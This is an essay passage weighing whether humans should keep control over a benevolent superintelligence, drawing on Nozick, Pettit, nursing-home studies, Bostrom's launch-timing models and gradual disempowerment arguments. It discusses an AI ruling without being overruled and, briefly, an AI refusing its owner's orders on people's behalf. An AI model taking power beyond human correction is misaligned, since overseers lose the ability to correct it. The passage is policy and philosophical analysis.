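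Meta publishes some of its models for anyone to download. On the same day as Zuckerberg's statement, it released Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer. People who download it can keep using and modifying it even if Meta later changes its policies, so they don't have to rely on the company's word. They would still depend on Meta or one of its rivals for a more capable model.

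## Whether control is worth having when life is already good

Suppose the AI companies keep all their promises. Disease and poverty are gone, people have friends and plenty to do, and an AI that nobody can overrule makes the large decisions well. Buterin would still call these people pets, but he says little about what they lack. There are at least three arguments that they lack something important. The arguments rest on different premises, and not all of them apply to a perfectly kind ruler.

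### Control as part of a good life

Directing one's own life may be good for a person in the way that friendship is, and not just as a means to other things. The argument runs:

1. Two lives can feel exactly the same from the inside although one is better for the person who lives it.
2. One thing that can make it better is that she really does and decides what she seems to be doing and deciding.
3. People in a cared-for outcome do not really decide some of the things that matter most to them.
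4. In that respect their lives are worse for them, however pleasant they are.

The usual support for the first premise is people's reluctance to plug into Nozick's experience machine. In his 1989 version, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, friendly beings from another galaxy provide machines for everybody, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. When the philosopher Dan Weijers tested Nozick's earlier version in 2014, 84% of participants preferred reality.

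People may refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to what is good for them. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study ignored the rules of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suspected that people mostly prefer whatever life they already have, so he reversed the choice. As The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged.

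De Brigard put this choice to 72 students in three groups of 24. He told one group that in reality they were in a maximum-security prison, and only 13% wanted to leave the machine. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54% wanted to leave. The last group was told they would wake up as multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and half wanted to leave. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes only the 13%, which exaggerates the result, since almost anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to a prison.

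De Brigard concluded that people's reluctance to plug in is no evidence that they value reality. He restated the case in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), adding risk aversion as another possible cause of that reluctance. But his figures can also support Nozick. About half of the students outside the prison group were willing to leave everyone they had ever known to live in reality, and their willingness to give up so much suggests that they valued it.

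Later tests suggest that several motives are at work. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, reports that changes to the story had raised the share of people choosing the machine by 40 percentage points. Removing distractions added 16 points, asking people to choose for a stranger added 12, and saying the stranger had already spent half her life in a machine added another 12. Preference for the status quo, which the last change addressed, therefore explained less than a third of the shift.

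Weijers then described a machine in which users would feel that they made their own decisions and struggled towards their goals, although they really did neither. Of 140 Americans, 42% thought that accepting a permanent place would be best for them. When he told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68% thought so. Being with other people therefore seems to be much of what people want from reality.

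This matters because people in a cared-for outcome can keep their friends. The machine removes real company, real achievements and true beliefs, yet its user chooses her whole life in advance. In a cared-for outcome, the friends and the mountains are real, but people have no say in how their world develops. People under Tegmark's protector god have a false belief about who runs their world, which makes them more like the machine's users than people who know that an AI is in charge.

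A better test would compare two towns that need a reservoir and differ only in who chooses the site. In one, the residents argue for a year, vote, and choose a good site. In the other, a wise steward picks the same site, and the residents spend those evenings on something they enjoy just as much. They know about the steward, and nobody deceives them. Some readers will think life is better in the first town because the residents built something together, while others will think the second town lacks nothing. The difference between the towns is less striking than the difference between a real marriage and a simulated one.

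The experience machine thought experiment gives some support to the view that doing things for real is part of a good life, but it has little bearing on collective control. It works best as an argument against an AI that makes people's personal choices for them or arranges their successes.

### Living at the mercy of a kind master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit is more directly concerned with who holds power. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose master is so kind that he never interferes. If freedom means that nobody interferes, this slave is free. Pettit thinks that is the wrong answer, because the slave does as he likes only for as long as his master lets him. He defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody else has the power to interfere at will in one's choices. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

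1. A person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her choices at will, whether or not he ever does.
2. An AI that nobody can check or remove has this power over everybody.
3. Being unfree in this way is bad even for someone who loses nothing else by it.
4. Life under such an AI is therefore bad in one respect, even if the AI leaves people alone.

Pettit later used the example of Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband indulges her in almost everything, but the law and customs of the time let him stop her whenever he likes, so she has a reason to keep him in a good mood. Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

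Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that the likelihood of interference is what matters. Most masters might change their minds, so most slaves have something to fear. If there were no chance that a master would interfere, it is hard to see what his slave would lack. Pettit answers that this view wrongly implies a slave could free himself by flattering his master. His answer is persuasive for human masters, whose moods change, but it is less clear that people would need to flatter an AI whose kindness didn't depend on how they behaved.

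Another objection is that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that a large enough group of citizens could always band together against any individual, however good the laws. Pettit's defenders can reply that such a group would first have to form, and that each person could refuse to join. That reply would not apply to an AI with its own robots, because it would not need anyone's agreement.

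Pettit requires those who hold power to answer to the people they hold it over, but he does not require people to make every decision themselves. On this view, an AI that planned the railways, ran the hospitals and set the taxes would not dominate anyone if people could question its decisions, reverse them and dismiss it. Buterin seems to want more human control than this, since people would still have little to do with running their world from day to day.

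### Insurance against a mistaken caretaker

Even someone who cares only about pleasure can have a reason to want control, because an AI that continues to care about people may still be wrong about what is good for them.

1. A caretaker's idea of people's good may be mistaken, or may become mistaken later.
2. If nobody else has any power, nobody can correct a mistake that the caretaker does not recognise.
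3. An uncorrected mistake could do great harm for a very long time.
4. People therefore have a reason to keep the power to correct it, even at some cost to their comfort.

Human caretakers have made mistakes of this kind. Until 1973 the American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, and many doctors who tried to cure it believed they were helping. Gay activists disrupted the association's meetings and argued with its members until it changed its position. If an all-powerful caretaker had permanently adopted the best medical opinion of 1950, the activists could not have changed its position.

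How much comfort people should give up to keep the power to correct an AI depends on how likely it is to make a serious mistake and how harmful that mistake would be. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI is wrong in a way that would permanently halve everyone's wellbeing. The expected loss is 2.5%, so people who want the highest expected wellbeing should give up at most 2.5% of it for a completely reliable power to correct the AI. If the mistake could be much worse, they should be willing to give up more.

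But people who can correct an AI's mistakes can also overrule it when it is right. A population that could overrule its AI doctor might ban a vaccine that works. Control is useful as insurance only if people are reasonably good at telling the AI's mistakes from decisions they don't understand, and this gets harder the further ahead of them the AI is. People have the advantage of knowing how their own lives feel, but a superintelligence could ask them about this and might predict the answers.

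People could reduce the danger by keeping only the power to stop or undo things. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends keeping options open by delaying events that could commit civilisation to one course. Its suggestions include preventing autocracy after advanced AI arrives and making new arrangements for global government explicitly temporary. If an AI's authority ended after twenty years unless people renewed it, they would only have to judge whether life had gone well, not understand each of its decisions. The AI would still have to give up power when its term ended.

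### An AI known to be perfectly benevolent

In a January 2026 essay, the economist Jakub Growiec asks when a future run by superintelligence could still be good. He thinks humans generally seek to maximise control. If he is right, losing control would frustrate one of their main desires. According to a desire theory of wellbeing, that would make their lives worse even if nothing else went wrong.

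People often hand over control to surgeons, pilots and friends who order for the table. This does not refute Growiec, because they can usually change surgeons or order for themselves next time. But it suggests that many people care less about making decisions than about being able to take back control. People may also want control mainly because they have learned not to trust whoever else would have it, so their wanting it does not make it valuable in itself.

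The case for a ruling AI is strongest if everybody knows that it wants what is good for people, is never wrong about what that is, and will stay that way after redesigning itself many times. Insurance would then be pointless. It would still be useful if the AI merely meant well, as many of the psychiatrists did, or if people were only fairly sure that it met these conditions. No real AI is likely to come with proof that it does, so the insurance argument applies to any handover people might actually face.

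If making real decisions is part of a good life, a perfectly benevolent AI will leave people decisions to make. If it keeps some for itself, it must have judged that people gain more from having those decisions made well than they lose by not making them. Someone who accepts that the AI is never wrong about what is good for people therefore can't object that it has overlooked the value of control.

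Only Pettit's argument still counts against this AI, because it does not depend on what the AI does. Even if the AI returned every decision to humans, they would be free in his sense only if it could not take those decisions back. In 1997, though, he called interference arbitrary if nothing forced the person interfering to follow the interests and ideas of those affected, so an AI built to be unable to ignore them might pass that test. *On the People's Terms* (2012) instead requires that the people affected control the interference, and an AI that nobody can overrule fails that test however it is built.

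Anyone who finds nothing wrong with a perfectly kind and reliable ruler should therefore reject Pettit's view of freedom, or at least doubt that such freedom is worth much. They could still oppose every AI ruler that anyone is likely to build.

### More choice in a nursing home

Nursing homes provide some evidence about people who are looked after. Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, suspected that residents decline partly because they have almost nothing to decide. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, they randomly assigned two similar floors of a home in Hamden, Connecticut, to different treatments. The administrator told residents on the fourth floor that they were responsible for themselves, while on the second floor she stressed the staff's responsibility for residents.

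Fourth-floor residents could also choose a plant to look after and which night to see a film. On the second floor, nurses watered the plants and staff chose the film night. Three weeks later, by the study's ratings, 93% of fourth-floor residents had improved overall, while 71% of second-floor residents had got worse.

Rodin and Langer reported in 1977 that 7 of the 47 fourth-floor residents (15%) had died within eighteen months, compared with 13 of 44 (30%) on the second floor. The result became famous, but a 1978 correction revised the statistical test, and the difference no longer met the usual standard of significance. If choice made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eleven.

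The design has other weaknesses. The study compared only two floors, so a cheerful nurse or a winter infection on one floor could have produced much of the difference. The database lists 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51%. Residents on the second floor were told that the staff would take care of everything, so the study may partly measure the harm of telling people this.

Other studies had mixed results. George Banziger and Sharon Roush reported similar benefits in 1983 when residents looked after a bird feeder. In 1976 Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit people in a retirement home. Residents who chose the times of the visits did better than those whose visitors came at random, but so did residents who only knew the times in advance. Predictability seemed to help as much as control. In 1978 Schulz and Barbara Hanusa found that both groups had declined sharply after the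 visits ended, while the other residents had stayed about the same.

If the results hold up, they support giving people small choices and real responsibilities, and not suddenly taking them away. They do not show that people need collective control. The fourth-floor residents had no vote on the budget and could not dismiss the administrator, who determined which choices they had. A benevolent dictator could offer people the same choices and responsibilities. A few weeks or months in one home also cannot show what would happen over centuries to people who had never run anything, or whose whole society had forgotten how to.

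### How humans have used control

People who defend human control should also consider how humans have used it. Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has occurred in a working democracy, which suggests that the problem was rulers nobody could correct. His observation supports the insurance argument.

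Democracies have done terrible things too, especially to people without a vote. Elected legislatures in the American South protected slavery for decades. Humans eventually abolished it, but too late for those who had died enslaved. A wise and kind AI might have ended slavery in a day, but an AI that had taken its values from the slaveholders might have protected it forever. It is also fair to compare AI rule with government by humans who have excellent AI advice, since they might govern much better than their ancestors did.

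In practice, "human control" may mean control by a handful of people. The arguments for control are weaker if the realistic alternative to a kind AI is a general with a robot army, because he would dominate everyone as completely as the AI would, he is more likely to be cruel, and nobody could correct him either. People living under past tyrants could at least wait for them to die, as Stalin did in 1953, but medicine that greatly extended life would remove that hope. Someone who wants humans to stay in charge therefore has to say which humans would be in charge and who could remove them.

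Most people already have very little share in running the world. A voter in a large country has one vote among tens of millions, and a foreign resident may have none. Someone in Luxembourg has no say in whether the United States and Russia fight a nuclear war, though it might kill her. Many such people have good lives and don't seem to miss having more control, which suggests that it isn't a large part of wellbeing.

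The best reply is that a person benefits from collective control even if her own share is tiny. She may never vote and still live better because other people can vote out a bad government. She would lose that protection if everybody lost the vote, but not if she alone did. But this is a reason to value control for its results. It does not show that a one-in-fifty-million share of control is good for her in itself, and it gives her no reason to object to a ruler known to be perfect.

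### What refusing help would cost

Refusing help can also lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths.

In Bostrom's simplest model, the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, people would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever and live about 1,400 more years on average. If launching superintelligence at once has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so any risk below about 97% is acceptable by this measure. If people with superintelligence would live only 60 more years, the limit falls to 33%.

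Bostrom then considers delaying superintelligence while researchers make AI safer. The tables in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best delay for different starting risks and rates of safety progress. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If it starts at 20%, the best delay is about eight months, and at 5% it is best not to wait. In a more detailed model, researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, so Bostrom suggests moving quickly until the technology is ready and then perhaps pausing for some months or a few years before using it fully.

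These calculations do not include control, but it could be added. Bostrom gives life before and after superintelligence separate quality weights, and someone who dreads becoming a pet can lower the second. On his figures, the later life is 35 times as long, so they would turn down a completely safe superintelligence only if they thought a year as a pet was worth less than a thirty-fifth of a year now. Very few people could believe that if life as a pet was otherwise pleasant.

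The result is much less extreme if people care more about the near future. At the 3% annual discount rate that Bostrom uses in several of his models, 40 years of remaining life count as about 18 years, and 1,400 years count as about 33. The acceptable risk of extinction then falls from 97% to 44%, if life is no better afterwards than it is now. Someone who values control highly might well think a year as a pet is worth less than about 56% of a year now, and could then reasonably refuse a safe superintelligence.

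The same numbers can justify a delay. Suppose that losing collective control would make life half as good. The average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during a one-year delay, so without discounting, the delay would be worth it for her if it raised the chance of keeping control by at least five percentage points. Nobody knows whether a year would achieve that. People's interests also conflict, because an 80-year-old with heart disease may not survive the wait, while a 20-year-old will live with the result for much longer. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should usually want an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off strengthens the case for speed.

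There are good reasons not to treat Bostrom's figures as advice. Average life expectancy can rise even when the outcome is terrible for most people. A launch certain to kill 97 of every 100 people would raise it if the other three lived 1,400 years each (3 × 1,400 is more than 100 × 40). Bostrom also considers only people who already exist. If future generations count too, a small reduction in the risk of extinction or permanent misrule could be worth a very long delay. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

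Bostrom adds that the tolerable probability of *misaligned* superintelligence could be as high as 100%, because such an AI might not kill everyone. Leaving out control makes the most difference here, because humans whom a misaligned AI kept alive for its own purposes would add to the total of life-years just as free people would. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that ordinary people also have values which such totals omit, such as living in a world they can understand. The reply was that the calculation is only one component of a fuller view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the case for rushing abhorrent and, at 58, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

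Insisting on human control could even reduce it. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause in AI development might push the world towards totalitarianism, and that an exemption for national security might put AI in the hands of the military. He also fears that a short pause could become permanent if the people who decide are always young and healthy enough to wait.

People might not have to choose between saving their lives and keeping control if less powerful AI could provide the medicine. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that, even without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They could then wait fifty years to launch superintelligence and run a smaller risk of dying before it arrives than they now run over ten years. They would have decades to make AI safe and decide how much power to give it. Bostrom doubts that such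 medicine will arrive quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people.

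## Whether people stay well off once they have lost control

Bostrom's calculations and Tegmark's more benign scenarios assume that an AI that has made people healthy and rich will keep them that way. Some researchers doubt this. They think people live well today largely because governments and companies need them, so people who gave up control for comfort would eventually lose the comfort too. If they are right, people cannot secure lasting wellbeing by giving up control. The insurance argument concerned a caretaker that might be mistaken about what is good for people, whereas these researchers worry that whoever runs the world will have no reason to take care of people at all.

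### Losing influence without a takeover

"Gradual Disempowerment", a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humans could lose influence as AI steadily improves and one organisation after another becomes able to manage without them. Unlike most accounts of AI catastrophe, this one does not depend on a machine wanting power or seizing it.

The argument begins with why large institutions serve people. Companies pay wages because they need workers, and they make things people like because people have wages to spend. Governments need taxes, soldiers and officials, and enough consent that most people obey the law willingly. Cultures need people to create and repeat their ideas. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a mostly critical post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, praises the point about culture. Until now, a culture that left its members unable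 to support themselves has tended to die out with them.

AI then takes over people's roles in the economy, politics and culture. It replaces workers first and later the people who make business decisions. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, interprets the paper as predicting an effective state run by AI, without democratic participation. AI also makes more and more of what people read and watch, and some of it may exploit their weaknesses. Nobody has to plan this. A company that kept its human managers while its rivals replaced theirs would lose business, much as Buterin's cautious general loses the war.

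Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. A government that comes to depend on taxes from AI companies has a reason to relax the rules that limit them. If the companies' systems write much of what voters read, voters may come to see those rules as old-fashioned. Voters without wages can't afford to fund a newspaper or party that disagrees. A conference version of the paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, adds that AI may give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which could make it harder for people to organise. According to the same paper, nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

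*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests why politicians might let it happen. In its scenario, set around 2049, they rush to help whenever an industry visibly collapses, and these emergencies distract them from the slower decline in what people contribute. Elections still take place, but representatives only ratify what AI systems recommend.

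There is little direct evidence yet that the loss of control Kulveit and colleagues fear has begun. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied smaller-scale disempowerment in people's actual use of language models, and describes the loss they fear as more permanent and pervasive. It also suggests how the smaller kind could lead to the larger. Teams of humans and AI might produce work that expresses different values from the work of humans alone. If these teams were also more efficient, they would drive humans working without AI out of business.

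### Governments that don't need taxpayers

The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series by Drago and Laine, concentrates on money. In their view, powerful organisations look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A government that relies on income tax gains when its citizens earn more, so it builds schools, roads and reliable courts. Once AI does the work, the government can rely on taxes from AI companies, and educating its citizens brings in almost nothing. Some people reply that parents will always want human teachers, but Drago and Laine answer that this doesn't give anyone with money a reason to fund the school.

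They compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have a long-term reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to work as soldiers and officials. AI keeps improving and could replace both groups.

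Drago and Laine accept that incentives do not determine everything, but they think incentives shape societies in the long run. One of their examples is bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron could equip large armies of ordinary men. Power then became less centralised, and economic inequality fell. Cheap autonomous drones could make ordinary soldiers unnecessary again.

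### An illustration with invented numbers

In a hypothetical country, the government spends 100 billion crowns a year, 60 billion of it from taxes on wages. Twenty years later, AI has doubled the budget to 200 billion, but wage taxes bring in only 20 billion, a tenth of the total. Ten AI companies pay the other 180 billion, or 18 billion each.

Suppose the country's workers all strike for a month to get longer parental leave. At the start, the strike costs the government 5 billion in wage taxes, or 5% of its budget, and the power stations and hospitals stop running. Twenty years later, the same strike costs about 1.7 billion, less than 1% of the budget, and machines keep everything running. If every worker emigrated, the government would by then lose only slightly more revenue than if one AI company moved abroad. So if that company opposes longer parental leave, the finance minister has about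 as much reason to please it as the entire workforce.

The government also has less reason to invest in people. A training programme that costs 3 billion a year and raises wage taxes by a tenth would at first bring in 6 billion a year, for a profit of 3 billion. Twenty years later it would bring in only 2 billion, for a loss of 1 billion.

The government has twice as much money as before, so it could still easily afford the training and the parental leave. It has lost only the financial reason to pay for them. The citizens can still vote, so how they fare depends on whether elections can bind a government that no longer needs voters for anything else.

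### Norway, Equatorial Guinea and Oman

Resource-rich states have differed widely in how well their people live. According to The Intelligence Curse, Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has an oil fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Its people are among the healthiest, best educated and richest in the world. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle keeps the oil money and most people live in abject poverty. Infant mortality there was 109 per 1,000 births in 2010, above the sub-Saharan African average of 89.

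When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy for decades, with honest officials and a press that watched them. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those which were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that good institutions can survive a large unearned income if they are in place before it arrives.

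But Norway's example doesn't show whether institutions can survive when the state doesn't need its people, because about 70% of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, close to Norway's share from oil, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine suggest watching for the curse in the sources of a state's revenue, but that measure would hardly distinguish these two countries. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and the Congo differ in too many other ways, and that nobody has proved good institutions alone saved Norway.

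Oman is a better match for Equatorial Guinea. From 1995 to 2014, both countries had slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. But child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, a claim that is hard to believe given that record.

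An autocrat who doesn't depend on his people's taxes may still look after them well. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers like Oman's built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt. If so, the Omanis did have bargaining power. Drago and Laine doubt that people could threaten a state that had AI surveillance and drones, and point out that a ruler who gives in can go back to repression later.

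### If the AI cares about people

Oil states may be a poor guide to a world run by AI, because their rulers are human. An AI that cared about people would not need an incentive to look after them. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, since humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent.

The post also doubts that all humans would lose power if alignment succeeded. Only dozens of people control the leading states and AI companies. They could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power and, if so, agree to compete less. The author guesses that everybody losing power despite successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as a few people holding extreme power, or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

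If a few dozen people stay in charge and billions do not, most of humanity is in the position of the citizens of an oil state. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Wiblin in August 2025 that people could lose control of the future even if every AI faithfully followed its operators' goals. For example, an AI loyal to a mining company would help it fight a tax that paid for hospitals.

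The reply therefore works only if the AI is loyal to people in general and will refuse its owner's orders for their sake. Somebody would have to build it that way, and nobody must be able to retrain it for worse purposes afterwards. Ordinary people could not enforce this themselves, just as they cannot enforce Anthropic's rule that Claude should refuse to help the company seize power.

### If people own the machines

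People without wages could live on profits instead. The Alignment Forum post points out that if workers receive no income, all of the economy's income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. These owners could have AI invest it for them. If AIs were paid wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *gradual disempowerment* similarly asks how shareholders are supposed to lose their purchasing power.

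Most people don't own enough shares to live on, so this reply works only if ownership spreads. Drago and Laine suggest a sovereign wealth fund with public stakes in highly automated companies, which would have to pay a fixed percentage directly to citizens. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

Recent economic models suggest that societies could afford to share the gains. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), AI raises some workers' wages and lowers others'. A tax on the winners can compensate the losers so that no group is worse off, and the required tax rate eventually falls. The model assumes that taxes don't change how much people work.

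Today's taxes would not automatically keep people well off. In the welfare states modelled in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), automation moves income from wages to capital, which governments tax more lightly. Tax revenue rises, but by less than the economy grows, so public services may be no easier to fund. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that payroll taxes generally fund retirement and healthcare programmes. These programmes therefore lose money when AI replaces workers, just as more people need them.

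New taxes on AI would have drawbacks too. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a tax leads companies to supply less AI, and output settles at about 78% of its level without the tax. The tax raises 5 to 25% less than it would if companies didn't react, and moving computers abroad reduces revenue further. It still raises a useful amount, so governments would have to weigh this revenue against the lost output.

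These models describe what a willing government could do. Shares have value only if courts enforce the owner's rights, and a public fund pays out only while the government obeys its own rules. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends has no other income. She has to trust the state to protect her property even when the state no longer needs her. People in Amodei's economy, where AIs decide what to reward, would have to trust the AIs in the same way.

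### If the law protects people in advance

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by saying humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The commenter who asked about shareholders also asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by saying that everyone is starving while the country builds gold statues for AI gods.

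Jedlička objects more broadly that gradual scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, and that they show society sliding towards catastrophe without any real opposition. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them and organise, as they have with earlier technologies. He thinks conflict could start before the most advanced AI arrives, simply because people expect it.

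This is a good reason to doubt that people would give up power quietly, but it doesn't show that they would win. A strike by the workers in the illustration could achieve a lot at the start but very little twenty years later. The Alignment Forum post argues that a gradual danger leaves more time to respond. That is true of many dangers, but this one also takes away people's means of responding, so they will be less able to act if they wait to understand it better.

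People could use their votes early, while they still have a lot of influence. Drago and Laine suggest a constitutional requirement that governments meet basic needs. The paper on token taxes argues that legislators must pass such a tax before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The tax would fall on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. A constitution would bind later governments only if somebody carried out the courts' orders. Today police officers and other officials do this, and they can refuse an illegal command. If AI replaced them, it would have to obey the courts even when the government told it not to. Drago and Laine themselves think that institutions alone would not be stable.

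### Pensioners, children and foreigners

Societies already look after people who have little bargaining power. Young children and elderly people in nursing homes have little power to strike or revolt, but most rich countries provide them with schools, pensions and medical care. Few people would say that countries do this for an economic return.

But children and pensioners have allies with bargaining power. Parents work and vote, and governments expect children to become taxpayers. Pensioners can vote, and the workers who pay for their pensions hope to draw one someday. Both groups rely on a large working population that can make the government keep its promises. If AI makes everyone dependent, no such population will be left to protect them.

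Foreign aid is a closer comparison, because people in poor countries cannot vote in rich ones and have little to threaten them with. Rich countries give less than 0.5% of their national income in official aid. So people do help strangers who have no power over them, but not very much.

Giving away a small share of output would help people more in a much larger economy. In the one Bostrom and his co-authors imagined, where 5% of output gives everyone $40,000 a year, half of 1% would provide $4,000 each. That is enough to end the worst poverty, but far from the luxury that the optimists promise. If the economy grew another tenfold, half of 1% would provide $40,000 each. On these assumptions, people could be comfortable for as long as the owners of AI were about as generous as rich countries are now, though people couldn't compel the owners to be.

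Drago and Laine accept that abundance could keep powerless people materially well off, but they warn that greed and competition have no natural stopping point. States that give their citizens a basic income could fall behind states that don't. This disadvantage is serious if the income takes half the budget, but very small if it takes half of 1%.

### Keeping people useful for longer

Drago and Laine mainly propose delaying the point at which nobody needs human work. Like Buterin, whose d/acc programme they endorse, they want to change which technologies people build. They favour AI that small businesses can adapt to their local knowledge, faster connections between people and computers, and tools that make workers more productive rather than agents that replace them. The delay would give people more time to acquire a stake in the AI economy and strengthen democratic institutions while powerful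 organisations still need their work.

They admit that this will not work forever. In 2025, they thought that AI would take almost seven years to be able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability if progress continued at the same rate. Faster progress could make the wait much shorter. For example, if their forecast assumed that the length of task AI can do doubles every seven months, a doubling every four months would cut the wait to about four years.

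Wages may also hold up better than in the invented country. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, labour's share of income falls while AI spreads, then recovers to between about 40% and 67%, depending on how many new tasks appear for people. Even at 40%, governments would have good reason to care whether their citizens could work. But the recovery requires tasks that employers would rather give to people than to machines, and a superintelligence would, by definition, be better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.
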